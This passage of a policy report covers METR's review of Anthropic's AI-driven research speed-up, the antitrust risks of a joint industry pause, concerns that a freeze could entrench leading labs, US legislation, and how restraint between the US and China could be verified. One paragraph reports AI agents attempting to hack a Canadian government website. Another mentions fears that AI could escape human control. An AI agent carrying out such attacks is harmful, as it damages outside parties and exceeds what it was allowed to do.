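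Employees reported much larger effects. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may have been overestimating, or they may have been right about their own tasks while experiments, chips or decisions still limited the pace of the work as a whole. METR found such reports hard to interpret.

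The largest limitation is that outsiders can't check the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative. Anthropic had also denied a few requests for data. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that explaining the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

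McCandlish's reason is a good one, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suspects the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence, and wants Congress to demand the full report. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

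Tech Trenches objects that Claude became less reliable for its author's programming during the same period. This was partly because Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code for about a month in the spring. The complaint about the product is fair, but it is little evidence of what Anthropic's models can do at full effort. It does illustrate the gap METR acknowledges between well-specified tests and ordinary work.

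METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outside reviewers are useful for raising this kind of disagreement, since a lab has obvious reasons to decide that it hasn't crossed a threshold.

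Faster progress makes pausing more valuable, but it also means that a lab that pauses alone falls further behind. A lab gaining 15 points a year on the Epoch index gives up about 1.7 points by stopping for six weeks. At twice that pace, it gives up about 3.5. METR's data end in October, so they can't show whether the delay to pretraining has slowed Anthropic down.

### Is a joint pause legal?

A lab that pauses alone makes no agreement with its competitors, so it faces little risk under American competition law. A joint pause is riskier because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

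Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers a scheme in which a lab tells its competitors when a model fails a safety threshold, and all of them stop developing models of that type until they have reduced the risk. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the things the Sherman Act was written to prevent.

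A joint pause by AI labs might violate antitrust law even if the labs intended it to protect the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could refuse to bid against one another on price because competition endangered the public. Labs that defended a pause by citing the dangers of AI would have to explain why their case was different.

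In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this will slow improvements to the subscriptions the plaintiffs pay for. The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement, and public support for the same idea from several chief executives isn't enough by itself. Altman did promise to match Anthropic's offer of access for evaluators, but that offer didn't limit output. The number of models released that autumn also makes a slowdown hard to prove.

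Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company that loses pays triple damages. Suppose a court found that slower progress had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for six months. The loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million.

Felstead describes four ways to reduce the legal risk.

| Route | What it would do | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The act already puts joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. Congress could extend it to temporary pauses with a specific safety trigger | It excludes agreements that restrict output until Congress changes it |
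| Copy the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Labs could share information about dangerous models without breaking competition law | It would cover sharing information, not pausing |
| Issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could say which safety work they consider acceptable | Guidelines don't bind courts |
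| Ask the Justice Department for a business review | Labs would learn in advance whether the department objected to a particular plan | Each plan needs its own request |

Guidelines and business reviews are the quickest routes because they don't need Congress. The two agencies withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024, but Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, voted against the withdrawal. But neither route would stop private lawsuits like the one the four consumers brought. Only legislation could do that reliably. A law that ordered every lab to pause would avoid most of the problem, since the labs would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

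The legal risk also varies with the kind of cooperation. Felstead's longer paper lists joint testing, sharing accident reports, pooling computing power and setting standards as alternatives to a joint pause. These are easier to defend because they don't directly reduce what customers can buy. Even so, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public, possibly because they feared attention from regulators.

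### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would make the leaders' advantage permanent. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that under an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies locked out of a market can only sell themselves to a leader or close.

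Whether this would happen depends on the design of the freeze. If no lab could train a better model than it already had, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind throughout the freeze. If every lab could develop up to a common limit, only the leaders would have to stop, and the institute could catch up in about six months at its current pace, which would weaken the leaders' position instead of protecting it. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown", which is different from a public rule that binds the strongest labs first.

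The cost of compliance is a more lasting problem. Suppose tests, audits and embedded evaluators cost a lab $50 million a year. Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a lab with revenue of $500 million would pay 10%. Amodei's proposed law would cover only labs at or near the frontier, so small companies would start paying just as they became serious competitors. Governments could reduce this barrier by paying for the evaluators or by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

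Competition can also conflict with safety. In Gan's model, a race between two labs is considerably less dangerous than a race between four or five. A rule that drove challengers out could therefore reduce the danger while raising prices and giving a few companies enormous power. People who worry mainly about catastrophe may accept that trade-off more readily than people who worry mainly about monopoly. A limit on all labs would make the trade-off less necessary, because an extra competitor adds less pressure if nobody may exceed the limit.

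### What American law requires

The main national measure of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord could reduce danger by increasing safety work but wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would still gain just as much from speeding up.

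Anthropic had also drafted a bill, which Politico reported on 16 October. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The requirement that the risk be imminent would have limited the bill's use for pacing development, because the danger from a training run may be uncertain and months away, and the model already exists by the time the danger is imminent.

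The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Critics said this would cancel parts of SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed. An Anthropic policy official soon said the company would revise this part, and Amodei's November essay says states should be free to go further than federal law. Anthropic may have changed its mind. But legislators will vote on bill text, and the essay names no bill, sponsor or committee for its proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

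### Restraint between states

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the United States afterwards announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement, China called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. In his November essay, Amodei praised the incident channel and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation.

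A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it doesn't limit what either country builds. KTVU's list of the year's incidents includes an attempt by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently say whose agents were responsible. If agents from an American lab did the same to a Chinese ministry, China might take it for a deliberate attack unless someone could quickly explain what had happened.

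Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wants much more than a hotline. She has proposed a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both countries can ensure that AI won't escape human control. Trump opposes a slowdown and has said that China is the only one happy about it.

Amodei's condition for an agreement with China is that it must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating wouldn't threaten a country's survival. A simple model shows why either could work. Suppose a country gains G by cheating without being caught and loses L if it is caught, and the probability of catching it is p. It does better by keeping the agreement if

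p > G / (G + L)

If G is 100 and L is 50, inspectors must catch more than two-thirds of cheating. If the agreement covers something less important, so that G is only 10, they need to catch only about one-sixth. Raising L to 200 while G stays at 100 lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-third. A country that expected cheating to win it permanent military superiority would have a very large G, and almost no inspection system would be good enough.

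The speed of detection matters as well as its probability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sustain pacing only if neither can develop a capability in secret for too long. A country that learned of a violation a year later might be unable to catch up, in which case its threat to resume racing would not deter violations.

Inspectors would also find some kinds of restraint much easier to verify than others. Satellites can help them find a large data centre, and they can tell from its electricity use whether it is idle. It is harder to tell from outside whether busy chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need access to the computers' records or special monitoring equipment, either of which could expose trade or military secrets. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence even though METR is an American non-profit it had invited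 in, so Chinese inspectors would presumably see less.

A lab that pauses alone prefers to use its chips for other work, as Anthropic can while it delays pretraining. That saves money, but it leaves a foreign rival with almost no way to confirm that the pause is real. Leaving data centres idle would be far more convincing, but it would cost the companies that own them much more.
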